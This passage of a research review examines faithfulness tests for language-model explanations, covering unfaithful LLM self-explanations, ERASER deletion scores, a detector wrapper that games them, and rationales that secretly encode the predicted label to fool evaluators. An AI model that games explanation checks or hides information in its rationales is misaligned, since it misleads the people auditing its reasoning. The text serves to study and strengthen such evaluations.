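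As Llama 3 learned e-SNLI, its accuracy rose, but agreement between the words it listed as reasons and those humans chose fell from 43.1% to 30.0%. Over the same period, agreement for a gradient-based method rose from 44.6% to 49.2%.

*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that such lists nevertheless often pass masking tests because they resemble human highlights, which also pass because they usually contain real evidence. A model that imitates people would therefore list influential words even if the list was not based on how it made its decision. If so, the lists should be least reliable where the model decides differently from people, for example by using a shortcut. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) likewise found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset, and concluded that such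 explanations cannot generally be trusted.

### Results from 2026

No 2026 study seems to have tested word highlights from the strongest current models. The newest models whose highlights have been compared directly with human ones are the open models in Brandl and Eberle's revised paper.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, could edit a text as little as possible so that their own answer would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, and larger models also made more of their edits inside text that people had highlighted. But when the researchers asked the models to name the key words before editing, more of the edits fell inside the highlights and fewer of them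 changed the answer. The researchers conclude that such a prompt can make explanations look more human without making them more faithful.

Two other papers disagree about how much a model can reveal about itself. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer, and that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for such explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured whether one model's written explanations helped other models predict its answers on similar inputs. Explanations from every model tested helped, and those from the best models corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. These explanations were full sentences, which can state a rule that a list of words cannot, so the result may not apply to highlights.

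## Deletion tests and how they can be misled

Agreement with human highlights cannot show whether a model used the words it selected, so researchers usually add a deletion test. The most common are ERASER's sufficiency, where a low score is good, and comprehensiveness, where a high score is good. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still relies on versions of both. Even randomly chosen words can get excellent scores on these tests, although an uninformative rationale should fail them, since a comma by itself supports no label and removing it takes away no evidence.

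### Raising both scores with a wrapper

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues raised the scores of existing classifiers while leaving their predictions and explanations on normal texts essentially unchanged. They could do this because a deletion test feeds the model fragments, which look very different from the complete texts that users submit.

They started with a BERT classifier and a method for finding the most important 10% of words in a text. From each training text they made two fragments, one with only the important words and one with only the rest. They then trained a second BERT model, the detector, to classify each input as a complete text, a set of important words or a remainder. For fragments, the detector was also trained to predict which label the classifier had given the original text.

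The detector and the classifier together form a wrapper. The wrapper returns the classifier's usual answer for a complete text. For a "positive" review, it returns 100% confidence in "positive" when given only the important words and 0% when given only the remaining words. In the paper's example, the classifier's confidence that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive falls from 70% to 40% when the important words are removed, so comprehensiveness is .30. The wrapper changes the 40% to 0%, which raises the score to .70, the highest possible for that review.

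Subtracting one score from the other shows why this works so well:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}-\text{sufficiency}=m(r)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j.$$

The model's confidence on the full text, $m(x)_j$, cancels out, leaving its confidence on the rationale $r$ minus its confidence on the rest of the text. The wrapper can set both values, and the maximum difference is 1.

The table gives the results for film reviews and for BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, using ERASER's sign convention for sufficiency. Integrated gradients scores each word by adding up how sensitive the output is to it along a path from a blank input to the real one.

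| Data and method | Comprehensiveness | With wrapper | Sufficiency | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, attention | .18 | .89 | .11 | .09 |
| Films, integrated gradients | .26 | .83 | .08 | .09 |
| Films, LIME | .38 | .82 | .01 | .00 |
| BoolQ, attention | .05 | .59 | .01 | −.16 |
| BoolQ, integrated gradients | .03 | .73 | .00 | −.25 |
| BoolQ, LIME | .09 | .73 | −.08 | −.26 |
| BoolQ, random words | .01 | .65 | .06 | −.12 |

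The classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4% on film reviews and 58.4% on BoolQ. With the wrapper, random words had a comprehensiveness of .65 on BoolQ, against .09 for LIME without it. Sufficiency improved less on film reviews because the classifier was already 85.8% confident on average when it received only the important words. The paper prints identical figures for random words on both datasets, probably by mistake. Those figures account for nearly all of the average sufficiency gain of .05 reported for film reviews.

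A developer would have to build such a wrapper on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that published scores are wrong. Removing the important words does destroy the wrapped model's confidence, so the scores arguably describe that model correctly. But this loss of confidence reveals nothing about how the model classifies complete texts, which is what the explanation is supposed to describe.

### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar input

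Even without a wrapper, an ordinary classifier's confidence may drop because the deleted words were evidence or only because the input now looks odd.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument needs strengthening. They point out that, for a particular trained model, removing the words clearly caused the drop. Their own objection is that a model's output on unfamiliar input depends partly on its random seed and training settings, which nobody expects an explanation to reflect.

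They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. A deletion test replaces the word with BERT's mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment training. Suppose two models trained with different seeds both give "gorgeous" a .90 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token .50 and the other gives it .80. Comprehensiveness is then .40 for the first model and .10 for the second, although both learned the same thing about "gorgeous".

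Hase and colleagues tested how much the method of removal matters by removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random from film-review sentences and SNLI sentence pairs. They removed the same words in several ways, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method. Replacing word vectors with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than inserting mask tokens did. Deleting words, as ERASER does, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than hiding them from the model's attention did. However, Kamp and colleagues found that deleting and masking the context gave similar sufficiency scores for human highlights.

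### Training on masked texts

Hase and colleagues propose making fragments familiar to the model by training on them. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average across six datasets and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

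Many deletion scores then got worse. LIME's comprehensiveness fell from .52 to .36 on BoolQ and from .34 to .22 on FEVER, and its sufficiency on SNLI worsened from .20 to .27. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had made good scores too easy to reach. Another possible reason is that a classifier trained on fragments learns to use whatever evidence remains, so losing a few words really does matter less to it. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations because it involves two different models.

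Their results also show how easily a selection can get a good sufficiency score. One of their methods tried random selections, within a budget of about 1,000 model runs per text, and kept the best-scoring one. With ordinary classifiers, its average sufficiency was negative on all five datasets in their main comparison, so the model was more confident on average with the selected words than with the full text. The method beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A low sufficiency score is therefore weak evidence of a good rationale if the selection method could search for low scores directly.

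In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) masked between 0% and 100% of the text in half of each training batch. When every word is masked, only the length of the text remains, so a sensible classifier should do at least as well as one that always gives the most common label. Ordinary RoBERTa models did worse than this baseline, but those trained on masked texts did at least as well. Training on masked texts did not reduce accuracy on complete texts across 16 datasets, although some larger models failed to train reliably on two synthetic tasks.

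They also check whether the masked test texts are still unfamiliar to the model, because the test masks particular words chosen by an explanation, while training masks random ones. The check compares the model's internal activations on the test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts and flags significant differences. It can show that a test is invalid, but passing it doesn't prove that the test is valid. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly counts a masking test as valid only if the model saw masked contexts during training.

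It is uncertain how much this repair matters for text. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) added increasing amounts of random noise to good explanations and checked whether deletion tests ranked the cleaner versions higher. On CIFAR-100 images, with one explanation method, the ordinary test of removing important pixels ranked them nearly backwards, with a correlation of −.81 with the correct order. Training on random masks and limiting how much the test removed raised the correlation to .60. On film-review sentences and BoolQ, with a recurrent network, the ordinary test already ranked the explanations almost perfectly. But the experiment did not include encoded rationales, which are much harder to recognise than random noise.

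Training on masked texts would not stop a determined developer from misleading a deletion test. Fragments remain easy to recognise, so after training the developer could add a wrapper that detects them. An auditor could avoid this problem by training the scoring model independently.

### Retraining after deletion

ROAR makes fragments familiar to the classifier in another way. It retrains the classifier on inputs without the supposedly important parts and measures how much accuracy falls. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and addressed a weakness in it. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", for example, a model might rely entirely on "great". If the test masks that word, the retrained classifier can learn from "liked" instead, so accuracy stays high and a correct explanation looks wrong.

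Recursive ROAR masks 10% of the words, retrains the classifier, recalculates which remaining words are important, and repeats. On one set of medical records, the simple gradient method appeared faithful only under this test. Across eight datasets and two kinds of model, no word-scoring method was consistently the most faithful. Repeated evidence can lower ordinary comprehensiveness in the same way.

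Retraining also lets the new classifier learn from the pattern of gaps. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, from the masks alone, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full images. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, but removing it leaves a gap on the same side, so the new classifier still gets the answer right and the explanation gets a bad score.

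An encoded rationale causes the opposite error, because a classifier retrained on the selected words can learn the code and make the rationale look sufficient.

Rong and colleagues make the gaps harder to see by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus some noise. With this method, rankings with and without retraining were similar enough (correlations of .84 and .94) that they dropped the retraining, which cut computing time by about 99%. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the method as a check against leakage. Words can't be averaged this way, so the closest equivalent is to fill the gaps with likely words from a language model. When Hase and colleagues tried this, accuracy was often more than 10 points below that of the best removal method. The added words can also introduce evidence that was never in the text.

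### Which model should do the scoring

Scoring a rationale extractor with its own predictor can mislead a deletion test, although that predictor is the obvious choice because it makes the prediction. The two are trained jointly, so the predictor learns any code that the extractor uses, and an encoded rationale is sufficient by construction.

The full text may also be unfamiliar to this predictor, the reverse of the problem with ordinary classifiers. Liu and colleagues' hotel-review predictors did no better than chance on complete reviews. If such a predictor gave the label a probability of .96 from the rationale and .50 from the full review, sufficiency would be .50 − .96 = −.46, which would look better than a perfect score of 0 whatever the rationale contained.

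Hsia and colleagues encoded the classifier's predicted label in their choice of words, using only that label to make the selection. For a film review classified as positive, they selected the words in it that were most strongly associated with positive reviews in the training data. Someone with the list of associations could recover the predicted label from a single selected token every time. EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on randomly masked texts, exposed this encoding because it was 61.5% accurate from that token, while the classifier was 92.5% accurate on full reviews.

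The gap closes with more tokens. EVAL-X was 77.6% accurate with five tokens, 89.4% with twenty and 92.4% with a hundred. The researchers treat a drop of more than 10% as a sign of encoding, so selections of ten or more tokens passed. This is a weakness of the test but not exactly an error by the evaluator, because words much more common in positive reviews are real evidence for a positive label. EVAL-X cannot detect that the selection was based on the predicted label and ignored how the classifier reached it.

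Anyone who can imitate the evaluator can also exploit it. Hsia and colleagues trained four approximate copies of it and selected words that most of the copies associated with the desired label. The real evaluator was 84.0% accurate when given only a single token.

The table compares the possible scoring models.

| Scoring model | Can it read the extractor's code? | Did it train on partial texts? |
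|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained predictor | yes | only on this extractor's rationales |
| Full-text classifier | no | no |
| New classifier trained on the rationales | yes, it can learn the code | only on this extractor's rationales |
| Separate classifier trained on full and randomly masked texts | no | yes, at many lengths if the masked share varies |

The separate classifier in the last row removes the blind spot and reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Varying the masked share means it also trains on texts as short as typical rationales. This classifier should have no role in training the extractor, because the extractor may learn to exploit its mistakes.

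Hase and colleagues object that scores from a separate evaluator may not reflect how the original model decides. This is a limitation, because the selected words can contain evidence that the original model did not use.

### When the scores disagree

Even with a suitable scoring model, evaluators must still choose among sufficiency, comprehensiveness and other criteria, which can favour different explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) breaks each of eight existing criteria into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ in the first two.

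They also construct a model with four input features to prove that the criteria can conflict. The table shows the model's results, rescaled so that its confidence on the full input is 1.00.

| Selected features | Confidence from these alone | Confidence from the rest | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | .05 | .30 | .95 | .70 |
| 2 and 3 | .35 | .25 | .65 | .75 |
| 3 and 4 | .30 | .05 | .70 | .95 |

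Features 2 and 3 score best on sufficiency, and features 3 and 4 score best on comprehensiveness. An explanation that ranks features 1 and 2 highest does best on infidelity, a test of how well importance scores predict the effect of changing the input, but that pair scores worst on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

The example shows that conflicts are possible, but the paper does not measure how often they happen. For images, Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods twice, first by removing the most important pixels first and then by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −.01, but it rose to .61 when the gaps left by the removed pixels were harder to see. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have come from a fault in the test.

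Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria also differ because they test different claims. They advise developers and auditors to decide what claim an explanation is used to make in its setting, choose a criterion that fits that claim, and report and justify the choice.

Their main case is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, listing the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that takes the difference between an applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference profile, and divides it among the factors. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure gives 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries.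 Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, an applicant reading the notice would have no reason to check it. The procedure may divide responsibility for the refusal reasonably and still be a poor way to show applicants what to correct.

For rationales, sufficiency is suited to testing whether the selected words are enough to support the prediction, and comprehensiveness to testing whether the prediction depends on them. Neither directly tests whether the extractor has hidden a code in its selection. The choice of scoring model matters more for detecting such a code than which of the two scores is used, but the framework offers little help in choosing a model because it treats the model as fixed.
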